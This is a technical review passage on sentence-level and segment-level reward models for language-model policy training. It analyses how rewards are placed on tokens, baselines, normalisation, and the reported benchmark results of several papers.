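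Discarding candidates only requires comparing different responses at about the same point. If the reward model gives all unfinished texts a low score, the order of the candidates doesn't change. A differential reward subtracts a response's earlier score from its later one without correcting for length, so the shrinking penalty becomes a reward for writing more. Li and colleagues found that longer prefixes score higher on average, and they raise their acceptance threshold as the response grows to compensate.

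The effect appears in the scores Sun and colleagues report for two responses to the bank-account prompt, one that refuses and one that starts to explain how hackers work.

| Response | After 256 tokens | Complete | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 2.92 | 8.19 | +5.27 |
| Starts to explain | −1.88 | −0.50 | +1.38 |

The order is right at both points, so early rejection would work. But the differential reward for the rest of the harmful response is positive, so the policy would be rewarded for continuing it even if the response didn't improve after its opening. Sentence-level training doesn't automatically prevent this, because adding the same constant to every sentence's reward leaves the training loss unchanged.

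The two uses also tolerate different amounts of error. Suppose each prefix score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two candidates whose true scores differ by 3 points will almost never be ranked in the wrong order, but a sentence that truly adds 0.3 points will get a negative differential reward about a third of the time, because the subtraction combines two errors. The real figure could be lower, since neighbouring prefixes share most of their text and probably some of their error, which would cancel.

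Prefix scores should work best when quality shows early, such as when a response refuses or misunderstands the question, and worst when a late step decides the result, as in a proof or a program. Most of the evidence for early rejection comes from general instructions and safety prompts, with prefixes that end after 256 tokens or at a natural break.

A direct test would train a response-level and a sentence-level model on the same data, then use both to score the same partial responses, each cut off at the end of a sentence. Comparing each score with the average result of many sampled continuations would show how well the score measures expected quality. Comparing the change in score over each sentence with human labels for that sentence would test the sentence rewards. A response-level model could do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

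## How sentence scores enter policy training

Policy training turns the reward model's scores into credit for individual tokens. A response-level model gives every token the same credit, apart from the KL penalty. With a sentence-level model, a token can get credit only for its own sentence and later ones. This might only reduce noise or also change what the policy learns, depending on whether the sentence rewards have learned weights.

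### Placing the rewards on tokens

The policy generates text without END tokens. Once it finishes a response, Qiu and colleagues run the SaT segmenter on the text, insert the END tokens and pass the result to the reward model. They then have to attach each sentence's reward to a token that the policy generated.

Qiu and colleagues use character positions to find the last token of each sentence. Tokenising each sentence separately can fail because a tokeniser can merge characters across a boundary, such as several spaces in a row, so the separate pieces don't always match the tokens that the policy produced. In the bread answer, the first sentence ends at character 44, so the token covering that character, the full stop, receives the sentence's reward. If one token covered both the full stop and a line break after it, that token would receive the reward. Tokens that don't end a sentence get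 zero.

They train the policy with Reinforce++, which uses PPO's loss but has no second network to estimate future reward. The credit for token t, known as its advantage, is

A_t = Σ_(i ≥ t) r_i − β Σ_(i ≥ t) log [π_old(a_i|s_i) / π_SFT(a_i|s_i)].

Here a_i is the token at position i, s_i is the prompt and the text before that token, r_i is the reward at that token, and π_old is the policy that wrote the response. The first sum is the return-to-go, and the second charges for the drift in the rest of the response. If ρ_t is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, training maximises the average of

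min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ).

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Clipping limits how much one round of training can change a probability. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% doesn't improve the training objective any further.

In the bread example, the weighted rewards of 0.40, 0.18 and −0.06 give returns-to-go of 0.52 for the first sentence, 0.12 for the second and −0.06 for the third. All the tokens in a sentence share its return, so "not" and "the" in the second sentence get the same credit. A response-level signal would give all three sentences 0.52.

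The KL penalty can also affect later sentences relatively more when their returns are smaller. Suppose the log ratios from the start of the second sentence to the end add up to 5. With β = 0.01, the value that Qiu and colleagues use for every reward model, the penalty is 0.05. It reduces a return of 0.52 by about 10%, to 0.47, and a return of 0.12 by about 42%, to 0.07.

Qiu and colleagues describe the reward on the boundary token inconsistently. Their advantage equation, read literally, multiplies the weight by the reward network's output, which is the prefix score. Their pseudo-code uses the unweighted difference between prefix scores. The table compares both with the weighted difference, the only one of the three that adds up to the response score.

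| Reward placed at each sentence end | Rewards | Returns-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| Response score, last token only | 0, 0, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 |
| Weight × difference | 0.40, 0.18, −0.06 | 0.52, 0.12, −0.06 |
| Difference alone (pseudo-code) | 0.80, 0.60, −0.30 | 1.10, 0.30, −0.30 |
| Weight × prefix score (equation, read literally) | 0.50, 0.48, 0.26 | 1.24, 0.74, 0.26 |

Taken literally, the equation would reward the bakery sentence, so it is probably loose notation. Qiu and colleagues cite the same equation when they train on differences from a response-level model. The choice between weighted and unweighted differences matters more than the notation, because the two train the policy towards different goals.

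### Differences without weights

Ignoring the clipping and the KL penalty, the policy moves in the direction of A_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t), summed over tokens and averaged over responses. The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the policy's parameters. Subtracting from A_t any number b(s_t) that depends only on the text before token t leaves this average unchanged, because

Σ_a π(a|s_t) b(s_t) ∇ log π(a|s_t) = b(s_t) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s_t) = b(s_t) ∇ 1 = 0.

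Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a number a baseline. With unweighted differences, the return-to-go for a token in sentence i is

d_i + d_(i+1) + … + d_n = p_n − p_(i−1).

The subtracted score, p_(i−1), covers only text that the policy wrote before sentence i. It is therefore a baseline, and the average update is the same as if every token received the final score p_n.

Suppose that after the advice about the fridge, the policy adds the bakery remark half the time and stops there the other half. The final score is 1.3 with the remark and 1.6 without it. The table shows how each choice changes the log-odds of adding the remark.

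| Choice | Update from the final score | Update from the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the remark | 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 | −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15 |
| Stops | 1.6 × (−0.5) = −0.80 | 0 × (−0.5) = 0 |
| Average | −0.075 | −0.075 |

Both signals make the remark less probable at the same average rate, but with the final score, a single response can cause a much larger update in the wrong direction. Other baselines could also remove this noise, and in this example subtracting the average score of 1.45 would remove all of it. A prefix score can do better in longer responses because it reflects how well the particular response has gone so far.

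This is an example of potential-based reward shaping. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step from state s to state s′ doesn't change which policy is best. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ can be any function of the state. For unweighted differences, γ is 1 and Φ is the latest prefix score, which falls to zero when the response ends. The best policy therefore stays the same however inaccurate the intermediate scores are, though bad scores make training noisier.

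This complicates a claim by Qiu and colleagues. They found that using differences between a response-level model's prefix scores as sentence rewards trained a worse policy than using the ordinary response score, and they attributed this to inaccurate sentence signals. But a response-level model has no learned sentence weights, so in theory both methods should have produced the same average policy update. Inaccurate prefix scores could still have added enough noise to hurt training. The implementation might also have broken the equivalence. For example, dividing each response's loss by its length would break it, because the length depends on later tokens. A segmenter that uses later text to decide where an earlier sentence ends could also break it.

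Another problem with using unweighted differences from a sentence-level model is that they train the policy to maximise the final prefix score alone. The model was not trained to rank responses by that score. Its preference loss used the weighted response score, in which the final prefix score has a coefficient of only 0.2 in the bread example.

### What the learned weights change

Weighted rewards add up to the response score R, so the total is the same as in response-level training and only its division within the response differs. For a token in sentence i, the return-to-go is

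R − (w_1 d_1 + … + w_(i−1) d_(i−1)).

The weights depend on the complete response and must sum to one, so each new sentence takes weight from the earlier ones. A choice in the third sentence can therefore change how much the first two contribute to the response score. The return-to-go leaves out this effect, which keeps the part in brackets from being a baseline.

Suppose the bread answer ends after two sentences and their weights keep the ratio of 5 to 3. The weights become 0.625 and 0.375, and the response score is 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.725. Two possible third sentences, each with a weight of 0.2, then have these effects:

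| Third sentence | Differential reward | Response score | Change from 0.725 | Return-to-go in that sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My cousin owns a bakery. | −0.3 | 0.52 | −0.205 | −0.06 |
| A paper bag keeps the crust crisp. | 0.3 | 0.64 | −0.085 | 0.06 |

The sentence-level penalty for the remark about the bakery is less than a third of the amount by which the remark lowers the response score. The tip about the paper bag also lowers the response score, because its reward is below the average of the other sentences' rewards, but the sentence-level signal encourages it. Most readers would probably want the tip, so the sentence-level signal could lead to a better answer here, even though it doesn't train the policy to maximise the response score.

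Because of the omitted effect, the arbitrary constant in the sentence rewards also affects training. Adding 0.5 to every sentence's reward leaves response-level training unchanged on average, because the constant acts as a baseline. With sentence-level returns, however, it changes the credit for the bakery sentence from −0.06 to 0.04. Two reward models that fit the preference data equally well can therefore push the policy in opposite directions.

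To keep the original goal, one could recompute the response score after each sentence, as if the response ended there, and use the change as the reward. In the bread example, these rewards would be 0.8, −0.075 and −0.205. The second is negative even though the advice about the fridge is useful, because a weighted average falls when a new sentence scores below the current average. Following the response score exactly is therefore not always desirable either.

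### Normalising and spreading segment rewards

Yin and colleagues train the reward model on the average of a response's segment rewards but train the policy to maximise their sum, which changes the goal. If one answer has four segments averaging 0.5 and another has eight averaging 0.4, the reward model ranks the first higher, but the policy would get a reward of 2.0 for the first and 3.2 for the second.

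They reduce this mismatch by normalising the rewards. PPO implementations usually subtract the mean score of complete responses from each score and divide by the standard deviation. Yin and colleagues found these figures unsuitable for segments, so they estimate the mean and standard deviation at each location. Location p is a segment's number divided by the number of segments in the response, so the last segment is at p = 1. They fit two straight lines to rewards from a calibration dataset,

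Mean(p) = a log p + b and Std(p) = c log p + e,

and replace each reward r with (r − Mean(p)) / Std(p).

With invented values of a = 0.2, b = 0.5, c = 0.1 and e = 0.4, the first of ten segments has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so a reward of 0.4 becomes 2.1, well above average. For the last segment, the same reward becomes −0.25, slightly below average. The formula could give an unusable standard deviation in long responses. With these values, the estimate reaches zero at p = 0.018 and is negative for the first of sixty segments, so an implementation would need to set a minimum.

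Subtracting the mean also removes the arbitrary constant. If every segment reward rises by 0.5, the mean at every location also rises by 0.5, and the normalised rewards stay the same. An average segment then adds nothing to the total, so a response no longer gains reward just by having more segments. If the mean in the earlier example were 0.3 everywhere, both answers would total 0.8 before division by the standard deviation. The reward model would still rank the first answer higher, so subtracting the mean reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

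Yin and colleagues then spread each reward evenly over the tokens in its segment, because long segments can leave the feedback sparse. If "in the fridge." has a reward of 0.5 and four tokens, each token gets 0.125. The returns from this segment are 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, so "fridge" gets credit for only half of the segment's reward, although it decides whether the advice is right. The reward model scores the segment only after the policy finishes it, so the share assigned to "in" and "the" also depends on the choice of "fridge" and is not a baseline.

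Spreading a segment's score equally across its tokens can still help if receiving part of the reward sooner makes the value network easier to train. Yin and colleagues report that it improves training. But every token in the segment gets the same share, so spreading adds no information about which tokens were good.

### Dividing a response's score between its sentences

Chen and colleagues divide an ordinary response-level score among the response's sentences according to how much the score changes when they replace each sentence with a slightly altered version. They create up to three versions of each sentence, each with a single word deleted, usually a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. A ten-sentence response therefore needs up to thirty extra scores from the reward model.

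For each altered version k of sentence i, they record the change in the response's score, ΔR_k, and the change in the sentence's embedding, δ_k. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning.) They then choose the influence vector v_i that minimises

Σ_k (ΔR_k − v_i · δ_k)² + 0.001 |v_i|².

The result measures how much the score changes for a given change in meaning. If deleting a word lowers the score by 0.3 and moves the embedding by 0.5, the influence vector has a length of about 0.6. If the score falls by the same amount but the embedding moves by only 0.1, the length is about 2.7.

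This doesn't directly measure how much the sentence contributes. Deleting "cousin" leaves "My owns a bakery", which may lower the score because it is ungrammatical. The bakery sentence would then appear influential even if removing it would improve the answer. Deleting whole sentences would be a more direct test, but Chen and colleagues discard versions that do this.

The bargaining step assigns each sentence a positive number β_i and combines the influence vectors into a shared direction, h = Σ_j β_j v_j. A sentence's utility is u_i = v_i · h, and the step looks for β values that make u_i β_i = 1 for every sentence. This rule is based on maximising the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, which heavily penalises giving any sentence a utility near zero. For example, if three influence vectors are at right angles and have lengths of 3, 2 and 1, their sentences get a half, a third and a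 sixth of the score.

In practice, Chen and colleagues use these shares to adjust PPO's advantage rather than to place rewards at sentence boundaries. A small network first divides each sentence's share among its tokens. If A is the advantage of the whole response, w_t is token t's share and w̄ is the average share, the token's advantage is

A_t = A × [(1 − λ) + λ clip(w_t / w̄)].

Clipping prevents extreme values, and λ controls how far the method departs from response-level training. Suppose the bread answer's sentences have 10, 8 and 6 tokens and the same three shares, with each share divided evenly among its sentence's tokens. With λ = 1 and no clipping, the multipliers are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.67. If A = 1, training still makes the bakery sentence more probable, but with two thirds of the usual strength.

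If the response does badly and A = −1, the multipliers stay the same, so training discourages the advice about the closed bag nearly twice as strongly as the remark about the bakery. The best sentence in a poor response can therefore be penalised the most.

Chen and colleagues' multipliers average 1 across the tokens in a response, so the average advantage stays at A before clipping. But the shares depend on the complete response, so the method doesn't preserve the average policy update and therefore changes the training objective, as learned weights do. Chen and colleagues defend it mainly as a way to stabilise training, and argue that very fine-grained rewards can amplify noise in the reward model.

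One of their arguments against response-level rewards is that all the tokens in a response tend to get advantages with the same sign. This is true when the baseline is poor, but a good value network can give different signs within one response. They also claim that advantages have larger variance for earlier tokens. Their formula doesn't support this, because it multiplies the variance of the final reward by γ^(2(T−t)), where t is the token's position and T is the last position. This factor is smaller for earlier tokens when γ is below 1, and the same for all tokens when γ = 1.

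### Whether training needs finer rewards

The baseline argument is also an objection to finer rewards. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, assume that each token has an unobservable true reward and that the response score is the sum of these rewards. Adding the rewards of all earlier tokens to a token's return-to-go gives the response score. This sum depends only on earlier text, so adding it doesn't change the average update. Training on the response score alone therefore gives the correct update on average, whatever the true token rewards are.

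The theorem requires token rewards that later text cannot change, and Qiu and colleagues' weighted rewards don't meet this condition. For their model, response-level training follows the response score on average, but sentence-level training doesn't. If the aim is to maximise that score, their sentence rewards are unnecessary and introduce bias.

The main reply is that training uses a limited number of samples, so noise can matter as much as bias. Qiu and colleagues train on about 21,000 prompts in batches of 1,024 responses, which makes about 21 batches if each prompt gets one response.

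Suppose a response has ten sentences whose rewards are independent, have equal variance and don't depend on later text. A response-level signal credits every sentence with all ten rewards. Returns-to-go credit each sentence with only its own reward and those of later sentences, so the first sentence's credit includes ten rewards and the last's includes one. The average is 5.5, so the variance of the credit is 45% lower on average. That reduction is worthwhile, but a good value network might reduce variance as much or more without sentence rewards.

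He and colleagues accept that practice can differ from the theory, and say that using token rewards directly may help early in training and that precise token rewards may improve performance. They also propose TRePO, which samples several continuations from different points in a response and scores the completed responses. A token's credit is the average score of continuations sampled after it minus the average score of those sampled before it. This is a differential reward, but it uses scores of finished responses instead of a reward model's scores of unfinished ones. Sampling the continuations takes a lot of compute, and He and colleagues leave experiments with TRePO to future work.

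They also ask whether token-level methods succeed because the rewards are better placed or because they contain more information, and consider the second explanation more likely. Qiu and colleagues' reward model could likewise train a better policy because it ranks complete responses better. To separate these effects, they train one policy on the model's sentence rewards and another on its aggregated response score. Both policies use the same reward model, but their training objectives still differ slightly because the aggregated score uses learned weights.

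A related question is whether a learner needs labels for individual steps in the first place. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider data that record only the total reward of each sequence of steps. They fit a reward function for single steps so that its totals match the recorded ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most a constant times

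H^(3/2) √( C log(M/δ) / N ).

H is the number of steps, N is the number of recorded sequences and M is the number of candidate reward functions. C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the pair occurs under the new policy to how often it occurs in the data. The error shrinks as N grows, so total rewards are enough to learn from, although the bound gets worse as sequences get longer. Jia and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their bound has an extra factor of V e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 1,200 when V is 3.

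The proof assumes that the true reward function is one of the candidates and that C is reasonably small. The second assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. In a board game, many sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a new policy may still reach familiar positions. In text generation, the state is all the text so far, so every different response reaches a different state. If a new policy makes each of 100 tokens in a response 1.1 times as probable, C is at least 1.1^100, or about 13,800. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting C essentially becomes the much larger whole-sequence measure that they otherwise avoid.

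Their method infers step rewards from total rewards and then trains on them, much as Qiu and colleagues do with preferences, so their result isn't an argument against sentence rewards either. It suggests that paying people to label each step may be unnecessary for finding a good policy, but it doesn't show that the inferred step rewards are individually correct.

Jia and colleagues also examine which step rewards are safe to use when a learner can sample continuations. One candidate is the Q-function, which is the value (expected final score) after a step. Another is the advantage function, which is the change in value that the step causes. They prove that training on the advantage function of any policy gives the same best policy as the original reward, while training on the Q-function can give a worse one.

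Suppose a response has two possible openings. After the safe opening, every ending scores 0.6. After the ambitious one, the given policy produces an ending that scores 1.0 one time in ten and an ending that scores 0 otherwise. V_0 is the expected score before the opening.

| Response | Q after the opening | Final score | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe opening | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 − V_0 |
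| Ambitious opening, best ending | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 − V_0 |

Adding the Q-values favours the safe opening, even though a policy could learn to write the better ending every time. Adding the advantages gives the correct order, because the expected score after the opening cancels. Prefix scores that measure expected quality work like Q-values, so placing them directly on the boundary tokens, as Qiu and colleagues' equation requires if read literally, can also wrongly favour the safe opening. Subtracting the previous prefix score from each one avoids this problem, as long as later text cannot change any weights applied to the differences.

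## Quality of the policies that result

Qiu and colleagues trained policies that help show whether a sentence-level reward model works by ranking complete responses better or by giving each sentence more accurate credit. They ran the experiment with two SFT models, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model.

### The reward model and the training signal

In each set, two policies learned from a response-level reward model, two from a sentence-level one, and a fifth from a token-level one. Within each pair, one policy received a single score at the end of the response, and the other received a reward at the end of every sentence. Qiu and colleagues used the differences between the response-level model's prefix scores as its sentence rewards.

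The table gives each policy's win rate (%) over its own SFT model and uses the paper's names for the runs. The AlpacaEval columns show the length-controlled rate followed by the raw rate. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, has only a raw rate.

| Run | Reward model | Signal | AlpacaEval, 3B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Response-level | Whole response | 55.97 / 71.55 | 59.73 / 69.25 | 74.90 | 58.70 |
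| Res2Sent | Response-level | Each sentence | 57.90 / 54.91 | 65.03 / 68.76 | 48.80 | 61.40 |
| Sent2Res | Sentence-level | Whole response | 60.32 / 77.27 | 63.41 / 70.87 | 74.40 | 58.70 |
| Sentence | Sentence-level | Each sentence | 60.32 / 78.39 | 71.52 / 75.65 | 76.00 | 63.00 |
| Token | Token-level | Each token | 55.06 / 70.06 | 60.88 / 73.60 | 74.70 | 63.80 |

For the 3B policy, most of the gain on AlpacaEval comes from changing the reward model. Replacing the response-level model with the sentence-level one, while still giving one score per response, raises the length-controlled win rate by 4.4 points and the raw rate by 5.7. Adding the sentence-level signal raises the raw rate by another 1.1 points and leaves the length-controlled rate unchanged.

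For the 8B policy, the sentence signal matters more. The better reward model adds 3.7 points to the length-controlled rate and 1.6 to the raw rate, and the sentence signal then adds another 8.1 and 4.8 points, respectively. By this calculation, the signal accounts for about 70% of the length-controlled gain and 75% of the raw gain.

These shares depend on which change is made first. If the 8B comparison first applies the response-level model's scores sentence by sentence, that change adds 5.3 points to the length-controlled rate, and the better reward model then adds 6.5. In this order, the gain is split more evenly between the two changes.

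It is unclear why the pattern differs between the two policies. Their SFT models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The 8B policies also write much longer answers, with more sentences to tell apart. But if sentence rewards are independent and equally variable, sentence-level credit reduces variance by 40% for five sentences and 47% for fifteen, so length alone would explain only a small part of the difference.

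Qiu and colleagues conclude from the Res2Sent runs that a response-level model gives inaccurate signals for sentences. The 3B result partly supports this, because the raw win rate falls by 16.6 points. But the answers are less than half as long, and after correcting for length, Res2Sent is 1.9 points ahead of Response. At 8B it is 5.3 points ahead on the length-controlled win rate, 2.7 ahead on Arena-Hard and 0.5 behind on the raw AlpacaEval win rate. Prefix differences from an ordinary reward model seem to have helped the 8B policy.

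Qiu and colleagues also plotted the sentence-level model's aggregated response score during 8B training. The policy trained on sentence rewards reached a substantially higher score in the same training time than the policy trained on the aggregated score. This is somewhat surprising, because the second policy was trained directly on the plotted score. The reduction in noise from sentence rewards probably outweighed the bias they introduced. A higher reward model score doesn't by itself mean better answers, but here the win rates rose too.

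### Arena-Hard and token-level rewards

Qiu and colleagues' Arena-Hard results do not support their claim of "absolute superiority" for the sentence-level model. At 8B, the token-level policy scores 63.80% and the sentence-level policy 63.00%. The gap is only four queries out of 500, so neither is clearly better.

The sentence-level reward model also brings no benefit on Arena-Hard when it gives a single score per response. Sent2Res is half a point behind Response at 3B and level with it at 8B. Using sentence-level scores instead adds 1.6 points at 3B and 4.3 at 8B. Of these differences, only the 4.3-point gain is large enough to be suggestive, since the standard error of a win rate near 60% on 500 queries is about 2.2 points.

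On AlpacaEval, the sentence-level policy beats the token-level policy at both 3B and 8B, with and without the correction for length. After the correction, it leads by 5.3 points at 3B and 10.6 points at 8B. In a separate comparison between 3B policies, a version without END tokens had a win rate of 51.93% against the token-level policy before the correction and 62.73% after it.

Part of this lead may come from the evaluation settings. Qiu and colleagues cut off AlpacaEval answers at 512 tokens, roughly 2,000 to 2,500 characters of English. The token-level policies' answers average more than 2,100 characters, so many probably ended mid-sentence. A judge would reasonably mark such answers down, and the correction for length doesn't compensate for the missing text.

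### Comparing the policies directly

The results in the table come from a version of the paper dated 10 June 2025. A version dated 11 June appears to leave out the 8B policies and Arena-Hard. The two versions may be parallel drafts, since they are dated only a day apart, and no widely known later publication settles which results should stand. The discrepancy matters because the 8B result on AlpacaEval is the strongest evidence for the sentence-level signal.

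The other version directly compares the sentence-level and response-level policies. The sentence-level policy won 56.0% of raw comparisons but only 51.4% after the correction for length. With 805 prompts, the standard error near 50% is about 1.8 points, so 51.4% is consistent with no difference in quality at equal length.

Win rates against a shared opponent can be turned into a prediction for a direct comparison by subtracting their log-odds, as in the Bradley-Terry model. For the 3B policies' length-controlled rates, this gives

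log(0.6032 / 0.3968) − log(0.5597 / 0.4403) = 0.42 − 0.24 = 0.18,

and σ(0.18) is about 54.5%. The raw rates give a prediction of 59.1%. Both are about 3 points above the direct results, which is a little under two standard errors. For the 8B policies, the same calculation predicts that the sentence-level policy would win 62.9% of length-controlled comparisons with the response-level one. A direct 8B comparison would be a good check on the largest gain in the table.

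Some repeated figures are also a reason for caution. At 3B, Sent2Res and Sentence have the same length-controlled rate, 60.32%, although their raw rates and answer lengths differ. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. The 3B Res2Sent row is identical to a row in the paper's ablation results. Qiu and colleagues may have reused one result for two settings they regard as equivalent. If so, the two rows come from a single experiment and do not confirm each other.

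### What a single run can show

Qiu and colleagues used the random seed 1234 in every reinforcement-learning experiment. This makes a run easier to repeat but doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed. Their table of win rates has no error bars, although they answered "yes" to a conference checklist question about reporting them.

The choice of prompts alone produces considerable noise. If the two policies' results on each prompt were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 2.2 points. At 3B, the sentence signal's raw gain of 1.1 points (nine more wins out of 805) is half the standard error, and the better reward model's gain of 5.7 points (46 more wins) is more than twice the standard error. The 8B sentence signal's raw gain of 4.8 points is also about twice the standard error. The standard error excludes variation between training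 runs, which can be larger.

The evaluation also adds noise, because the policies sampled their AlpacaEval answers at a temperature of 1.0, where a model picks each token with the probability it predicts. A second set of answers from the same policy would get a somewhat different win rate.

Using the same KL coefficient for every reward model may also make the comparison unfair. The penalty for a given drift from the SFT model is fixed, but the reward that the policy can gain by drifting depends on the scale of the scores. If one model's scores vary twice as much as another's, the penalty is in effect half as large for a policy trained on them. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would remove any advantage this gave either model.

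### Choosing the best of N responses

Best-of-N sampling tests the reward model without the noise of policy training. Qiu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at a temperature of 0.6. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from sets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The judge compared that response with Llama's greedy response, generated by always taking the most probable next token.

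The sentence-level model's choices won more often than those of the response-level and token-level models for every N on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Qiu and colleagues report a 7% improvement over the baselines on AlpacaEval at N = 32. If this means 7 percentage points, the difference is about 56 prompts, which is too many to attribute to the choice of prompts.

The results for the five values of N are not independent, because the smaller sets are subsets of the same 32 responses. If the sentence-level model happens to give a high score to an especially good answer among the first two, that answer can raise its win rate at every larger N. The win rates are also not corrected for length, so part of the lead could come from selecting longer answers.

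The best-of-N result is still the cleanest evidence that the sentence-level model ranks everyday answers better than the baselines do. The model's gains in RewardBench accuracy were mostly in reasoning, so they did not imply an advantage on AlpacaEval. The best-of-N result also fits the 3B policies, where the better reward model helped even with a single score per response. It fits the 8B policies less well, because the same change raised their raw win rate by only 1.6 points.

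### How far to trust the judge

Language models judged all of these comparisons. Qiu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 as their main judge after comparing it with GPT-4o.

| Judge | Agreement with human annotators | Variance of judgements | Rate of favouring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.60% | 12.50 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 69.17% | 14.62 | 0.68 |

DeepSeek-V3 is slightly better on every measure, though the difference in agreement is very small. Its prompt asks for a ranking of the two answers, so a win rate of 75% measures how often the judge preferred the policy's answer, not by how much.

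An agreement rate of about 70% sounds low for measuring differences of a few points. If the judge reversed the right verdict at random in 30.4% of cases, a policy whose answers were always better would win only 69.6% of comparisons. Several policies in the table have higher raw rates than that, so the judge's errors cannot be random. One harmless explanation is that they occur mostly on close pairs, where people also disagree with each other. A more worrying possibility is that the judge and the reward models share preferences that people don't, since the reward models learned from GPT-4's ratings and the judge is another language model.

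Qiu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge, and their method again beat the baselines. This rules out a quirk of DeepSeek-V3 as the explanation, but the result could still reflect a preference that both judges share. Human ratings on even a few hundred prompts would test that possibility.

The paper's sample answers are weaker evidence, and its assessments of them are questionable. When asked about weird Christmas traditions, the token-level and sentence-level policies begin their answers with the same sentence, which claims that adults in England fill their own stockings. Qiu and colleagues mark it as false only in the token-level policy's answer. They also praise the sentence-level policy's answer for accurately describing "Lichterketten" as wreaths with candles, but the German word means strings of lights.

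The other prompt asks for a C++ function that converts Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, to HTML. The sentence-level policy's function puts the entire input between one pair of paragraph tags, so a heading such as "# Recipes" would keep its hash sign and appear as ordinary text. Qiu and colleagues call this solution functional. It does a little more than the response-level policy's function, which returns its input unchanged, but neither is usable as a converter.

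### Segments, sentences and tokens compared

Yin and colleagues compared more unit sizes, trained with PPO, and tested against much stronger opponents. Their policies faced GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval and an early version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, so win rates of 30% are respectable and cannot be compared with Qiu and colleagues' 60% or 70%. They also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4o as the judge. They trained their reward models on preference-700K, a mixture of public preference datasets.

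The table shows their results for Phi-3-mini Instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The last two rows combine one kind of reward model with the other kind of signal.

| Reward model and signal | AlpacaEval, length-controlled / raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.89 / 14.41 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
| Response-level | 27.05 / 29.07 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| Sentence-level | 25.56 / 32.92 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
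| Segment-level | 31.05 / 34.53 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Token-level | 27.82 / 26.46 | 27.2 | 7.58 |
| Response-level model, segment signal | 14.39 / 6.46 | 11.1 | 6.61 |
| Segment-level model, response signal | 27.15 / 28.20 | 30.9 | 7.38 |

The segment-level policy does best on every measure. The sentence-level policy beats the response-level one on AlpacaEval's raw win rate, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and trails it only on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, by 1.5 points. These results are more mixed than Yin and colleagues' conclusion that sentence-level rewards don't generally improve on response-level ones. Their sentence-level baseline also differs from the method Qiu and colleagues propose, and nobody seems to have compared segment-level rewards with Qiu and colleagues' method on the same data.

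The last two rows also separate the effect of the reward model from that of the signal. Changing the reward model while keeping a single score per response raises the length-corrected rate only from 27.05% to 27.15%. Adding the segment signal then raises it to 31.05%. This resembles Qiu and colleagues' 8B result more than their 3B result, although the policy is closer in size to their 3B model.

But the segment signal also changes the policy's objective from the average of the segment rewards to their sum, so the extra 3.9 points could come from better credit assignment, the different objective, or both.

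When Yin and colleagues used a response-level model to score individual segments, the policy ended up worse than before training, with its raw win rate falling from 14.41% to 6.46%. Qiu and colleagues' Res2Sent policies did much better, possibly because they were rewarded with the difference between successive prefix scores. Yin and colleagues may have used the prefix scores themselves, as they do with their segment-level model. If so, their policy was maximising a sum that can favour the wrong response, and the result is evidence against using a response-level model in this way but provides little evidence about subtraction.

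Yin and colleagues repeated the main comparison with two other starting models but left out the sentence-level baseline. The figures are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates followed by Arena-Hard win rates.

| Reward model | Phi-3.1-mini SFT | Llama 3 8B SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.93 / 14.5 | 16.31 / 10.4 |
| Response-level | 19.39 / 19.5 | 21.20 / 18.7 |
| Token-level | 22.48 / 23.2 | 23.84 / 26.0 |
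| Segment-level | 26.19 / 28.5 | 25.11 / 30.4 |

The segment-level policy again leads on both benchmarks. A consistent order across three starting models is more convincing than a large gap in one run. But the size of the lead varies, and with Llama 3 8B it is only 1.3 points over the token-level policy on AlpacaEval and 0.02 on MT-Bench. Token-level rewards also beat response-level ones on both benchmarks here, which is hard to reconcile with the view that tokens are too small to score usefully.

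The choice of normaliser affects the results more than the size of the unit. Yin and colleagues used Phi-3-mini to test three alternatives to their position-adjusted normaliser.

| Normalisation of segment rewards | AlpacaEval, length-controlled / raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64 / 24.10 | 29.9 |
| Mean and deviation of all segment rewards | 17.34 / 22.11 | 31.3 |
| Mean and deviation of final segment rewards | 20.30 / 24.72 | 29.2 |
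| Adjusted for position | 31.05 / 34.53 | 34.0 |

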